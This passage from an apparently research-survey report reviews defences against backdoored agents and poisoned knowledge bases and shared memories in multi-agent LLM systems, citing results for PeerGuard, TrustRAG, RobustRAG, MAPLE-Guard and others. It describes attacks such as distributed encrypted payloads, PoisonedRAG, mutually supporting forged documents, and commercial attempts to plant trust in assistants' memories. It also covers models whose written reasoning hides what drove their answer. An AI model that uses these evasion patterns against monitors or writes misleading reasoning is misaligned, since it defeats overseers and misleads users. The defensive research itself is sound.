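|---|---|---|---|
| Both agents poisoned | GPT-4o | 77–95% | 2.1–8.4% |
| Both agents poisoned | Llama 3 70B | 78–97% | 0.5–7.6% |
| One agent poisoned | GPT-4o | 80–95% | 0.5–6.1% |
| One agent poisoned | Llama 3 70B | 85–96% | 0.5–4.2% |
| Neither poisoned | GPT-4o | not applicable | 1.3–4.8% |
| Neither poisoned | Llama 3 70B | not applicable | 0.5–7.0% |

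The true positive rate was far lower with two simpler ways of eliciting the reasoning: 39% to 77% when the prompt only told agents to think step by step, and 12% to 49% with automatically generated examples of reasoning. PeerGuard's template probably does better because an agent that has to assess every option writes more text that could contradict a fixed answer. Its highest false positive rates were all on the academic questions, and the rate never exceeded 4.2% on the other sets.

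Fan and Li measure detection but do not report how often the pair ended with the right answer, so the defence success rate is unknown. They also tested the method in two agent frameworks, AutoGen and CAMEL, where it detected more than 70% of triggered inputs with both agents poisoned. For larger groups, they propose having every agent inspect the reasoning of all the others, but they tested only pairs. A larger group would need many more checks and a rule for combining conflicting verdicts.

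PeerGuard also relies on poisoned agents to check other agents honestly. Fan and Li assert that being compromised does not impair an agent's ability to inspect others, and their data allow one test of this claim. A poisoned peer inspected the first agent when both agents were poisoned, and a clean peer inspected it when only the first was poisoned. The true positive rates in these two conditions were within two percentage points of each other for seven of the eight combinations of model and question set. The exception was Llama 3 on academic questions, where the rate was 78% with the poisoned checker and 85% with the clean one.

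This backdoor did little harm to peer checking, but its instruction covered only how to answer multiple-choice questions, not how to judge a peer. An attacker who fully controls an agent also controls what it reports about the others. The evidence therefore applies better to an agent with one narrow fault than to a hostile agent.

Planting the backdoors through prompts probably also made them easier to detect. The model's weights were unaltered, so it could reason to the correct option and then follow the hidden instruction when it gave its answer. A backdoor trained into the weights might distort the reasoning too. Li and colleagues expect the mechanism to be similar but left that case for future work, so ReAgent's more mixed results are better evidence about backdoors in weights. Multiple-choice questions are also unusually easy to check, since each answer is a single letter. A 20-page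 report or a large code change is harder to check, because even an honest agent's reasoning would not mention every detail.

### Attacks with matching reasoning

Consistency checks are likely to miss an attack if the model's reasoning supports the attacker's answer. Li and colleagues tested their detection method against attacks that teach the model a plausible but false line of reasoning from the trigger to the output. On school arithmetic, the method still detected 77% of triggered inputs with GPT-4o and 67% with Gemini. On a letter-manipulation task, it detected only 52% with GPT-4o and 38% with Gemini.

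*Critical-CoT* (Truong and Le, 2026) later tested Chain-of-Scrutiny against a backdoor that adds a false step to the model's chain of reasoning, leading to a wrong answer. Without a defence, OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-20B included the false step in 87% to 90% of triggered cases. Chain-of-Scrutiny lowered this to 60% to 64%, but also reduced accuracy on clean questions by about four to six percentage points.

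Truong and Le instead fine-tune the model to recognise suspicious phrases and reasoning steps and then ignore them. This brought the rate below 1% and lowered accuracy by about two points or less. However, the defender needs access to the weights. The method also looks for odd phrases, so it may miss a backdoor that responds to a topic or an intention. It's unclear how well it works on new triggers, because the paper describes its two test triggers as unseen but also lists them as examples of the triggers used in training.

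Other attacks leave the agents' reasoning untouched. *Early Detection of Distributed Backdoors in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Fernandez Arias, Mistry and colleagues, 2026) studies an attack in which compromised tools insert encrypted fragments of a program into their replies. No agent holds the whole program, and each continues its honest task. After the agents finish, an outside component assembles the fragments and runs the program. A consistency check would find no mismatch between the agents' reasoning and their answers or actions, and the general-purpose safety monitors in the study could not separate attacked runs from safe ones.

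Detection worked when it examined the data instead of the reasoning. A classifier that read each run as it happened flagged 99.5% of successful attacks, usually about twelve steps before the attack succeeded, and wrongly flagged about 1% of the runs that contained no fragments. It relied heavily on the length and randomness of the encrypted text, and flagged attacks later when Fernandez Arias and colleagues removed those clues.

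A similar problem arises when an agent accepts a false claim from a poisoned document or a compromised agent and reasons correctly from it. Its answer is then consistent with its reasoning, so neither ReAgent nor PeerGuard would have much to detect.

### Whether written reasoning is faithful

Researchers call written reasoning faithful if it reflects what led the model to its answer. They usually test this by adding a hint to a question, such as a professor's supposed opinion, and examining cases where the hint changed the answer. If the reasoning in those cases never mentions the hint, it omits what changed the answer.

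Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, ran this test on 12 open-weight reasoning models, using 498 questions and six kinds of hint. The models acknowledged the hint in 39.7% to 89.9% of the cases where it had influenced their answer. Training method and model family predicted the rate better than size did. Young also cites earlier results of 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1. The rates depend partly on how responses are classified, and three methods applied to the same responses gave rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart.

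Unfaithful reasoning also occurs without planted hints. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) cites frontier models that answered "yes" to both "Is X greater than Y?" and "Is Y greater than X?", and gave an argument each time.

However, Zaman and Srivastava (2025) argue in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* that reasoning that doesn't mention a hint may be incomplete rather than unfaithful, because any written account leaves things out. In some models, more than half of the cases labelled unfaithful for omitting the hint were faithful by other measures. Letting models write more raised the share that mentioned the hint to as much as 90% in some settings.

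Faithfulness also seems to depend on the task. According to research reviewed in *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026), reasoning tends to be faithful when the model needs it to reach the answer, while on other questions a model may settle on an answer early and keep writing. Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues at Google DeepMind found in *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) that frontier models' reasoning on hard problems was mostly readable and complete. They caution that their measure does not replace tests against models trying to evade a monitor.

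A hidden hint resembles a trigger because both change an answer for reasons the user cannot see. But the rates at which models acknowledge hints do not translate directly into detection rates for ReAgent or PeerGuard, which need only a contradiction and do not rely on the model admitting what influenced it. Both defences fail when the model omits the real cause and writes a coherent justification instead. This is probably easier when the backdoor only has to change a multiple-choice answer than when it has to carry out a long plan, which the model may need to reason through in writing. A mismatch is therefore a useful warning, but the absence of one is only weak evidence that an agent has not been compromised. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) similarly recommends that developers keep using written reasoning for monitoring but not treat it as a sufficient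 explanation without further verification.

How well agents can check one another also depends on which text they receive. Reasoning models write private reasoning before a visible answer. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (Young, 2026) examined 10,506 cases in which a model had followed a misleading hint, searching both the reasoning and the answer for words related to the hint. In 55.4% of cases, only the private reasoning mentioned the hint, and in another 11.8% neither did. The first figure ranged from 20% to 95% across models. These are rough estimates because a keyword search misses paraphrases, but an agent that sees only the visible answer would clearly lack much of the evidence. Sharing the private reasoning would give checkers more to examine, but it would also give a compromised agent more text with which to influence them.

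## Filtering poisoned documents from shared knowledge bases

An agent can reason soundly from a false document and pass every check on its reasoning, so some defences examine the documents instead. Before answering, an agent often searches a knowledge base, a store of documents cut into short passages. It may hold company files, web pages or memories that the agents wrote themselves. Researchers call this set-up retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). An embedding model turns each passage $p$ into a vector $E(p)$, a list of numbers that places texts with similar meanings close together. It does the same with the query $q$, and the retriever scores each passage by a measure such as

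$$s(q,p) = E(q) \cdot E(p)$$

The retriever then puts the $k$ highest-scoring passages, often five or ten, into the agent's prompt along with the question.

To succeed, a poisoned passage must rank high enough in retrieval to enter the prompt and then lead the model to give the attacker's answer. A large store offers little protection, because only the passages closest to the query are retrieved. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) describes PoisonedRAG, an attack that many later papers use as a test. With five documents planted in a store of more than 10,000, the attack produced the attacker's chosen answer over 90% of the time. In most tests of retrieval defences, attack success rate (ASR) is the share of questions on which the system gives the attacker's wrong answer.

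### One passage, several agents

If eight agents look up the same question in the same store, they will probably all receive the same poisoned passage. Suppose the passage misleads an agent 20% of the time. If the agents erred independently, five or more would be wrong in only about 1% of cases. But if they also share a model, the passage may mislead all of them or none. The majority would then be wrong in 20% of cases, and eight matching answers would be little better evidence than one. Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026) similarly warn in *Cordon-MAS* that agents with the same corrupted context can amplify the poison together.

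### Screening passages before use

The simplest filters look for telltale features in the text. *CamoDocs* (Jung, Zheng et al., 2026) tested one that removes any passage closely repeating the user's question, as many planted passages do. With this filter, three older attacks succeeded less than 12% of the time on three open-weight models. The filter had little effect on accuracy when there was no attack, because harmless passages rarely repeat a whole question. However, a newer attack whose passages lack this feature succeeded 26% to 78% of the time. When a language model was used to judge each passage instead, the newer attack still succeeded 70% of the time on GPT-5.4-mini and 68% on Claude Haiku 4.5.

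Some filters measure perplexity instead, on the theory that planted text reads unnaturally. In *TrustRAG*, Zhou, Lee and colleagues (2025) found that the perplexity of clean and malicious passages overlapped considerably. *RAGSentinel* (2026) raises the more general concern that the attacker controls the text such filters examine.

Combining several checks makes evasion harder. *TRIS* (Bin Munir, Ononto et al., 2026) clusters passages using a separate embedding model, looks for structural signs of an attack, and uses a language model to check whether the evidence is consistent. When an adaptive attacker reworded passages to evade the structural check, adding the consistency check reduced the attack success rate from 32% to 15% on Natural Questions, a set of real search queries. It also raised clean accuracy by 18 percentage points.

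*RAGuard* (2026) combines a retrieval filter with a test of how each passage affects the model's answer. The model answers from all the retrieved passages, then answers again with each one left out in turn. The test should detect a passage that changes the answer by itself, but two poisoned passages making the same claim could escape detection, since removing either leaves the claim in place. The paper's tests don't include PoisonedRAG, and the paper lists that comparison as the most important next step.

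### Finding suspicious clusters

Passages planted to support the same false answer tend to resemble one another. TrustRAG uses k-means, a clustering algorithm, to divide the retrieved passages into two groups. If the passages in one group have unusually similar embeddings and wording, it discards that group. The language model then generates information about the question from its training alone and compares this with the remaining passages. It drops passages that conflict or seem irrelevant, and answers from whichever source it rates as more reliable.

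Clustering works poorly against a single poisoned passage, which has no near-duplicates. With Llama 3.1 8B on Natural Questions, one such passage had an ASR of 73% without a defence, 50% after clustering and 9% after both stages. When 40% of the passages were poisoned, clustering alone reduced ASR from 93% to 2%. Zhou, Lee and colleagues also tested single poisoned passages on Mistral Nemo 12B and GPT-4o, and on two more datasets, MS MARCO and HotpotQA. Across the nine combinations of model and dataset, PoisonedRAG's ASR ranged from 24% to 81% without a defence and from 4% to 18% with TrustRAG, which caused no loss of clean accuracy.

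Those datasets suit TrustRAG because models have already learned many of the answers. Llama 3.1 8B answered 70% of the Natural Questions items correctly without retrieving anything. Jung and colleagues tried the defence on NeoQA, whose questions concern fictional events that aren't in the model's training data. With no attack under way, TrustRAG removed 91% of the retrieved passages, and accuracy fell from 29.1% to 5.8%, close to the 3.3% that the model scored without retrieval. Changing the clustering threshold never raised accuracy above 12.6%. A company's internal documents are probably more like NeoQA than Natural Questions, because they won't have been in the model's training data.

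Protection also varies by attack. In Jung and colleagues' tests, TrustRAG was the strongest of seven defences against the newer attack, with an ASR of 9% to 29%. But when Yu and colleagues tested it against a different attack, ASR was 26.0% with TrustRAG and 27.5% without any defence.

*Addressing Corpus Knowledge Poisoning Attacks on RAG Using Sparse Attention* (2026) proposes restricting which parts of the input the model can attend to, instead of removing passages. The paper reports better results than earlier defences against a single poisoned document, and recommends combining the method with a filter when there are several.

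### Answering from each passage separately

When a model reads ten passages together, one of them can affect how it interprets the rest. *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) introduced RobustRAG, a defence that prevents this. The model answers the question from each passage separately, or says that it doesn't know, so each poisoned passage can corrupt only one answer. The system then combines the answers.

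Suppose an agent retrieves ten passages about the year a factory opened, and two are poisoned. The eight clean passages produce six votes for 2014, one for 2012 and one "don't know". If both poisoned passages support 2016, the correct answer, 2014, wins by six votes to two. The attacker does best by supporting 2012 instead, but 2014 still wins by six votes to three.

In general, let $n_1$ be the number of votes that the clean passages give to their leading answer, $n_2$ the number they give to the runner-up, and $k'$ the number of poisoned passages. The attacker cannot change the winner if

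$$n_1 - n_2 > k'$$

This holds whatever the poisoned passages contain, even if the attacker knows every detail of the defence. But the defence protects whichever answer the clean passages favour, so that answer has to be correct. The table shows how the outcome changes when fewer of the eight clean passages contain the answer.

| Clean votes for the right answer | Clean votes for the runner-up | Don't know | Worst result with two poisoned passages |
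|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 1 | 1 | Right answer wins 6–3 |
| 3 | 1 | 4 | Tie, 3–3 |
| 1 | 0 | 7 | Wrong answer wins 2–1 |

The weakness in the last row is serious for specialised knowledge bases, where a fact may appear in only one document. Retrieving more passages does not help if the extra ones don't contain the answer.

Free-text answers are harder to count, because "Everest" and "the highest mountain is Mount Everest" mean the same thing. So RobustRAG extracts keywords from each answer and counts each keyword once per answer. It keeps keywords that appear in at least $\mu = \min(\alpha n, \beta)$ answers, where $n$ is the number of answers other than "don't know". The model then answers using only these keywords. Xiang and colleagues set $\alpha = 0.2$ and $\beta = 3$ for short answers, so with ten answers a keyword needs to appear in only two. Two poisoned passages that agree could therefore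 get their keyword past the filter. A higher threshold would block it but would also discard correct answers that few passages support. A second version skips keywords and adds up the next-word probabilities that the model computes from each passage.

To find out how often a guarantee holds for free text, the researchers identify the keywords an attacker could add or keep out, generate an answer from every possible combination and record the worst one. With one poisoned passage in ten, they could guarantee a correct answer to 69% to 71% of multiple-choice questions about recent news. For short written answers, the figures were 31% to 38% on the news questions and 26% to 36% on Natural Questions. The tests used Mistral 7B and Llama 2 7B, with 100 questions per dataset. The calculation requires clean passages and the correct answer, so operators can use it to evaluate a defence on a test set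 but not to check whether a live answer is safe.

RobustRAG did better against actual attacks than these worst-case figures suggest. On the short-answer questions, it cut PoisonedRAG's ASR from 37–80% to 3–15%. Clean accuracy mostly stayed within a few points of the undefended system's, and the largest loss was 7 points. But in Zhou, Lee and colleagues' tests with GPT-4o, the keyword version answered only 45% of clean Natural Questions items correctly, compared with 76% for the undefended system. The two papers' results may differ partly because Xiang and colleagues used Google Search, which often returns several pages stating the same fact.

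### When the guarantee fails

RobustRAG offers no guarantee once half the retrieved passages are poisoned. When Jung and colleagues planted ten poisoned passages for each question, the PoisonedRAG attack succeeded against RobustRAG in 41% to 53% of cases. Xu and colleagues report a warning that attackers of agent systems may be able to ensure that every retrieved item is poisoned. In that case, no method of combining the passages can recover the correct answer.

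Another problem is that some questions require facts from several passages, so no single passage supports an answer. Putting passages in small groups helps, and groups of three eliminated RobustRAG's 7-point loss of clean accuracy. But ten passages form only four such groups, and two poisoned passages could corrupt half of them.

Tan, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *PRA-RAG*, form every possible subset of $n$ passages instead. They represent each subset by its embeddings, find the smallest region that contains more than half of the subsets, and give the model a weighted average of the passages in the subset at its centre. The guarantee requires most subsets to be free of poison:

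$$\binom{k-k'}{n} > \frac{1}{2}\binom{k}{n}$$

If two of ten passages are poisoned, 28 of the 45 possible pairs are clean, so the condition holds. With subsets of three, only 56 of 120 are clean, so it fails. The main experiments used subsets of three from eight passages, for which the guarantee covers only one poisoned passage.

This guarantee is also weaker than RobustRAG's because it limits how far poison can move the combined embedding but doesn't ensure a correct answer. With Mistral 7B on Natural Questions, the average limit under PoisonedRAG was 1.23 radians, or about 70 degrees, which probably leaves room for a large change in meaning.

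Tan and colleagues compared PRA-RAG with other defences on Mistral 7B, with 20% of the retrieved passages poisoned, and found that PRA-RAG had the lowest attack success rate (ASR). Each cell in the table gives clean accuracy followed by ASR.

| Defence | Natural Questions | MS MARCO | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61% / 46% | 58% / 18% | 55% / 48% |
| RobustRAG (keywords) | 67% / 9% | 61% / 12% | 57% / 24% |
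| TrustRAG | 65% / 3% | 67% / 8% | 50% / 10% |
| PRA-RAG | 60% / 1% | 57% / 1% | 49% / 3% |

With PRA-RAG, the attack success rate stayed at or below 9% across four attacks and six models, including GPT-5-mini. PRA-RAG reduced clean accuracy more on Vicuna 7B, from 67% to 53% on Natural Questions. The clean accuracy figures are somewhat uncertain because the paper reports both 38% and 49% for Mistral on HotpotQA.

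### Tests with several agents

Few researchers have tested these defences in groups of agents. *A Survey on Agentic Security* (Shahriar, Rahman and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 274 papers and found that most concern single agents. It also found that defences against poisoning receive less attention than defences against injection.

*Architecture Matters* (Korn, 2026) compared four designs on 921 Natural Questions items, all using GPT-5-mini. In the debate design, ten agents each read one passage and then discussed their answers. The other designs were a standard system that read ten passages at once, an agent that could search repeatedly, and a recursive system that used code to examine about 2,600 passages. Korn planted one passage per question, either a plain falsehood or a version optimised to be retrieved and believed. Each design's attack success rate (ASR) covers only the questions that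 it had answered correctly without an attack and for which it retrieved the planted passage.

| Design | Clean accuracy | ASR, plain falsehood | ASR, optimised passage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 92.0% | 49.3% | 81.9% |
| Repeated search | 92.4% | 14.9% | 43.8% |
| Debate | 56.6% | 44.7% | 45.5% |
| Recursive | 91.5% | 16.1% | 24.4% |

Only one of the ten debating agents held the poisoned passage, yet the attack succeeded almost half the time. This may be partly because Korn required only one of the ten clean passages to contain the answer, so many agents may have had nothing useful to contribute. The agents also read one another's answers, which removes the isolation that RobustRAG's guarantee requires. The results may understate what debate can do, because Korn's version differed from the original design and failed to give a definite answer to 41% of questions even without an attack.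 The recursive system's advantage may come partly from having many more clean passages.

Cordon-MAS is a multi-agent system built specifically to resist poisoned documents. One agent reads the retrieved documents and reduces them to short factual claims. A second agent checks the claims against one another, a third decides whether enough evidence remains, and a fourth writes the answer without seeing the documents. The checking agent gives each claim $c$ a risk score

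$$R(c) = I(c)\,(1 - S(c))$$

where $I$ measures how much removing the claim changes the answer, and $S$ is the share of related claims from other documents that agree with it. The agent rejects any claim scoring above 0.65. For example, a claim with an influence of 0.9 and no support scores 0.9 and fails, but with half the related claims in agreement it scores 0.45 and passes.

Yu and colleagues tested this defence on five datasets with 50 questions each, using DeepSeek-Chat. It reduced the average attack success rate from 27.5% to 2.1%, while RobustRAG reduced it to 14.3% and a debate among agents to 16.8%. In a separate test on two of the datasets, simply telling a model to look for contradictions reduced the rate only from 34% to 24%. The model sometimes identified a contradiction but still endorsed the false claim.

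Cordon-MAS answered only 60% of clean questions, but its answers were more often correct than the undefended system's, so its overall share of correct answers was about 49%, close to the undefended system's 53%. Some of the refusals may result directly from the risk score, which penalises a claim found in only one document equally whether it is true or false. The system did worst on HotpotQA, where it answered 40% of clean questions, because it extracts claims from each document separately and many HotpotQA questions require combining claims from several documents.

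Poisoned documents that support one another raise $S$ and so lower the risk score. When Yu and colleagues planted such documents, the attack got through the whole pipeline 63% of the time. They suggest checking claims against sources outside the knowledge base, or weighting documents by where they came from. ASR on one dataset of scientific claims also ranged from 2% to 26.5% depending on the sample of questions, so the 2.1% average may be too low even for attacks that use a single document.

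## Protecting the memory that agents write and share

The defences for knowledge bases mostly assume that the store was filled before the agents read it, but an agent's memory keeps growing during normal work. After a task, the agent may save a summary, a fact about the user or a series of steps that worked, and it retrieves these records in later tasks much as it would documents. Torres, Shrestha and Misra (2026), in *When Agents Remember Too Much*, attacked five kinds of assistant agent using only poisoned emails, with no access to the memory stores. The agents saved about 98% of the planted items, which then changed their behaviour about 60% of the time.

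Saving a memory can also hide where its content came from. When an agent summarises hostile material, the agent really did write the summary. *MemLineage* (2026), which proposes signed records of what each memory derives from, argues that a filter reading only the text cannot tell such a summary from a harmless one. Errors can also compound, because an agent that acts on a poisoned memory and saves the result creates an apparent precedent for the same mistake in the next task.

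Some memories are private to one agent, and others are shared. Moving a record from a private store to a shared one is called promotion. *MAPLE-Guard* (Xiong, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes how a poisoned record can sit unused for several rounds, be promoted, and then reach an agent that never exchanged a message with the one that wrote it. A defence that monitors only message channels would have nothing to inspect when the harm occurs.

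### Attempts on deployed assistants

Companies have already tried to manipulate the memories of commercial assistants. In February, Microsoft (2026) reported 50 distinct attempts by 31 companies. Its researchers found them over 60 days in links sent by email. Many of the links sat behind website buttons that offered to summarise a page with AI. Clicking a button opened the visitor's assistant with a request to summarise the page and remember the company as a trusted source. The companies were real businesses in fields such as finance, health and law. Free tools for building these buttons were easy to find.

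These are counts of attempts, and Microsoft did not report how many assistants stored the planted preference. The effect varied between assistants and changed over time. In several cases, Microsoft could no longer reproduce behaviour that others had reported in its assistant, Copilot.

Microsoft advises users to look through their assistant's saved memories and delete any they don't recognise. This is practical for one person with a short list of saved facts, but much less practical for a store that several agents fill with thousands of records.

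### Why a check at writing is not enough

An obvious defence is to inspect each record before saving it. Gao, Xia and colleagues (2026) tested this in *MemPoison* on 1,227 cases and ten language models, dividing the attacks into three levels. At level 1, a single record is visibly harmful. At level 2, the attacker spreads the harm over several records that each look plausible and mislead the agent only when it retrieves them together. At level 3, a record does nothing until a particular kind of ordinary task comes up.

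The table shows how often the agent gave the attacker's intended response, averaged over the models.

| Defence | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | All cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.4% | 51.7% | 76.7% | 62.6% |
| Consistency check at writing | 4.8% | 22.5% | 27.8% | 20.1% |
| Language model as judge at writing | 12.1% | 22.4% | 19.2% | 17.8% |
| Source reliability at retrieval | 43.7% | 17.0% | 71.8% | 52.4% |
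| Combination of checks | 3.9% | 11.6% | 14.2% | 10.7% |

The consistency check stopped nearly all level 1 attacks, but more than a fifth of attacks at the other levels still succeeded. Weighing sources at retrieval did little against single records, but it beat both write-time checks at level 2, probably because keeping just one of the necessary fragments out of the prompt is enough to stop the attack. The combination of checks at both stages did best at every level. None of these defences reduced accuracy on clean tasks by as much as one percentage point.

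Gao and colleagues also measured how records work together. Let $\Delta_i$ be the change in the agent's response when record $i$ is left out, and $\Delta_{ij}$ the change when records $i$ and $j$ are both left out. The interaction between them is

$$\Omega_{ij} = \Delta_i + \Delta_j - \Delta_{ij}$$

Suppose an attack needs both records, and a complete change of response counts as 1. Removing either record or both restores the right response, so $\Omega_{ij} = 1 + 1 - 1 = 1$. The average interaction for level 2 attacks was 0.18. A check that reads one new record at a time cannot measure this interaction, because the other fragments may not exist yet and nobody knows which query will bring them together.

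Records that entered memory from other agents or from tools corrupted behaviour more often than records from users. This is a particular concern for multi-agent systems, where most of what an agent reads may come from those two sources.

### When a model scores its own memories

Some systems give each candidate memory a trust score and save it only if the score is high enough. *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents* (Sunil, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) tested this on agents that answer questions about hospital patients. All staff shared one memory, and the attacks tried to make the agent return one patient's data in place of another's. The score combined a model's judgement of the agent's output with pattern matching, safety checks on the code the agent wrote, and comparison with known answers. The score also fell as a memory aged.

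With GPT-4o-mini, the defence rejected all 23 candidate memories, including harmless ones. This kept out poisoned memories but left the agent with no long-term memory. With Gemini 2.0 Flash, it accepted 82 of 151 candidates, and 54 of those 82 were poisoned.

Careful calibration of the threshold, which the researchers recommend, could not have separated poisoned from harmless memories in the Gemini run, because every accepted memory had a perfect score of 1.0. The same model served as both agent and guard, and an argument that misled the agent seems to have misled the guard too.

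The study's results on undefended agents are more encouraging. With an empty memory, the attack succeeded 62% of the time on GPT-4o-mini. When the memory already held six legitimate records, two of them about the targeted patient, the rate fell to about 7%, because the agent retrieved genuine records in place of poisoned ones. Retrieving more records weakened this protection. In a related test, the attack success rate rose from 6% with three retrieved records to 38% with ten. Existing records therefore offer some protection on subjects the memory covers well, but probably little on those it barely covers.

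### MAPLE-Guard's four checks

MAPLE-Guard relies less on judging the text and more on where a memory came from and how earlier tasks that used it turned out. It attaches a hidden record to each memory, with its source, its history of handoffs, who may read it, and running scores for trust, hazard and utility. Eight signals, each between 0 and 1, make up a risk score:

$$r(m) = \sum_{k=1}^{8} w_k r_k(m)$$

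| Signal | Weight | What raises it |
|---|---|---|
| Provenance | 0.24 | An outside or unverified source |
| Lineage | 0.20 | Handoffs between agents, promotion or tool output in the memory's history |
| Self-claim | 0.14 | Text that describes itself as verified or successful |
| Instruction | 0.14 | Text that tells agents to reuse or prioritise it |
| Answer binding | 0.12 | Text that ties a question to a particular answer option |
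| Trigger | 0.10 | Unusual cue words, especially where they relate to the query |
| Cluster | 0.04 | More than half of the comparable memories giving the same answer |
| Agent distrust | 0.02 | Low trust in the agent that wrote it |

Fixed rules compute all of these scores without calling a language model. Suppose a memory began as the output of an outside tool and passed from one agent to another. It might score 0.85 for provenance, 0.72 for lineage, 0.5 for agent distrust and 0 for the rest. Its risk is then $0.24 \times 0.85 + 0.20 \times 0.72 + 0.02 \times 0.5$, or about 0.36.

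MAPLE-Guard uses this score, together with rules about particular signals, at three of its four checks:

- **Writing.** The guard rejects memories that contain passwords or similar secrets. It quarantines a memory with a risk of 0.50 or more and a suspicious origin, which keeps the record but makes it inactive. For some less risky memories it adds a notice that the evidence is unverified, though the original text stays in place.
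- **Retrieval.** The guard ranks memories by relevance, utility and trust, with deductions for risk, and blocks any with a risk of 0.48 or more.
- **Promotion.** The limit drops to 0.34, since a mistake here can expose every agent that reads the shared store.
- **Reuse by another agent.** The guard confirms that the memory is active and that the second agent may read it. It does not apply a new risk limit.

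The example memory's total score is low enough for it to be saved and used privately, but too high for promotion. Under these weights, provenance, lineage and agent distrust add up to at most 0.46, so even a memory with the most suspect origin can't reach the retrieval limit unless its wording or another signal raises the score. A poisoned memory that avoids the listed phrases could stay under that limit, although separate rules on trust and hazard might still catch it.

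After each task, the guard updates the utility of every memory that the agents used:

$$\text{new utility} = 0.8 \times \text{old utility} + 0.2 \times \text{outcome}$$

The outcome is +1 if the task succeeded and −1 if it failed. A memory with a utility of 0.5 falls to $0.8 \times 0.5 - 0.2 = 0.2$ after a failure, or rises to 0.6 after a success. The retrieval ranking score includes 0.8 times the utility, so the failure lowers the memory's score by 0.24, a substantial drop given that a perfect match with the query adds 1. Trust changes more slowly, rising by 0.03 after a success and falling by 0.05 after a failure.

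The rule assigns credit only roughly. A harmless memory loses utility if the agents retrieve it alongside a poisoned one, and a poisoned memory gains utility whenever a task succeeds despite it. An attacker could exploit this with Level 3 records in MemPoison's scheme, since a record that stays harmless through many ordinary tasks would gain utility before it does any damage.

### How much the extra checks add

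Xiong and colleagues tested systems of eight agents, three of them attackers, over three rounds. The most informative experiment compared all four checks with a retrieval filter that used the same risk score, metadata and updates. Agents built on Gemma 4 31B chose which action to take in a simplified version of AppWorld, a benchmark set in everyday apps. The defence success rate (MDSR), averaged over star, chain, tree and random topologies, rose from 65.0% with the retrieval filter alone to 88.4% with all four checks. The share of outputs from non-attacking agents that were wrong and drew on poisoned memory fell from 21.6% to 0.1%.

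The two versions differed only in where they intervened, so the result is good evidence that retrieval filtering leaves a gap. In a separate test on long user histories, the researchers removed one check at a time. Removing the promotion check did the most harm, lowering MDSR from 73.6% to 60.0%.

The gain depends heavily on feedback that a working system may not have. The +1 or −1 came from the benchmark, which compares answers with an answer key. Without this feedback, MDSR with all four checks fell to 67.7%, barely above the retrieval filter that still had feedback. Stopping only the utility updates lowered it almost as much, to 68.1%. Some real tasks supply comparable signals, such as whether a program passes its tests or a customer reopens a complaint, but for a market analysis it may take months to learn whether the answer was right.

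MAPLE-Guard also depends on accurate metadata. An attacker who could forge a memory's author or source would undermine its two most heavily weighted signals. The experiments did not include such an attacker, and the simulated attackers did not know about the guard.

Results varied considerably across tests and models. The table lists MDSR first without a defence, then with PIGuard (a classifier that screens retrieved memories for prompt injection), and then with MAPLE-Guard.

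| Test | Qwen3.5 122B | Gemma 4 31B |
|---|---|---|
| Academic questions (MMLU) | 46.7 / 72.2 / 89.5% | 22.0 / 14.7 / 56.2% |
| Long user histories (LongMemEval) | 54.0 / 79.1 / 74.3% | 38.2 / 55.4 / 42.3% |
| App actions (AppWorld) | 42.5 / 99.4 / 99.8% | 24.1 / 24.8 / 95.3% |
| Attacks through tools (InjecAgent) | 79.8 / 95.6 / 98.3% | 14.8 / 60.5 / 33.3% |

PIGuard did better on long user histories with both models, and much better on tool attacks with Gemma. The two methods seem to catch different things, since using both on Gemma raised MDSR on the long histories to 69.6%, well above either alone. Six guards that watch agents' messages were no substitute. On AppWorld with Gemma, none of them achieved an MDSR above 24.2%, practically the same as no defence. (A fifth test, on commonsense questions, says less about real use, because the software set some of the starting trust values from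 the attackers' known roles.)

Without an attack, MAPLE-Guard lowered MDSR by at most 1.5 points and sometimes raised it. It was less protective in larger groups. With 30 agents, it reduced the share of outputs damaged by poisoned memory only from 26.5% to 23.2%, and with 50 agents from 24.3% to 21.8%. The proportion of attackers stayed the same in those tests, so the larger groups also contained more attackers.

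### Comparing memories with one another

*A-MemGuard* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) looks for poisoned memories by checking whether related memories lead to the same conclusion. The agent retrieves several memories and reasons separately from each about what to do. The defence scores each line of reasoning by how far it diverges from the rest, and filters out the memories behind the outliers. The paper presents this as a way to catch memories that look harmless by themselves and do damage only in a particular context.

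The second part is a separate store of lessons. When the defence finds an anomalous memory, it saves a description of the faulty reasoning, and the agent consults these lessons before acting on later tasks. This is meant to stop the agent from using a past mistake as a model. However, if the defence wrongly flags a correct but unusual memory, the resulting lesson could steer the agent away from the right answer in later tasks.

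A-MemGuard needs enough independent memories to form a consensus. *MemForm* (2026) tested an adaptation in which a query that retrieved only one record skipped the check, since there was no other record to compare it with. According to *Your Agent's Memories Are Not Its Own* (2026), A-MemGuard is effective when an attacker plants few records but fails when the store holds so many consistent forgeries that they form the consensus. Sharing a memory makes this more likely if several infected agents write the same false conclusion into it.

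It is also unclear how well the method works for plain facts. Torres and colleagues say it doesn't apply to such facts, because a stored phone number comes with no reasoning to compare. An agent could still compare what it would do with each of two conflicting numbers, but that wouldn't show which number was right.

### Repairing stored experience

Deleting a suspicious memory also deletes whatever was useful in it. In *ExpGuard*, Chen, Pan and colleagues (2026) try to repair the memory instead. In their example, an agent learns from an unverified note that routine cleanup means emptying the whole workspace. When a user later asks it to remove temporary files, the agent deletes the project as well. The advice about cleaning up is worth keeping, provided the agent respects the limits of the new task.

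To learn which memories are risky, the researchers run the same task twice from the same saved state, once with the original memory and once with a version whose directions they have neutralised. They label the memory an attack risk for that task if the attack succeeds only with the original, and a task-failure risk if the task succeeds only with the neutralised version. They then train a neural network to predict both risks from the memory's text, the current task, and a graph linking the memory to the past actions and files it came from.

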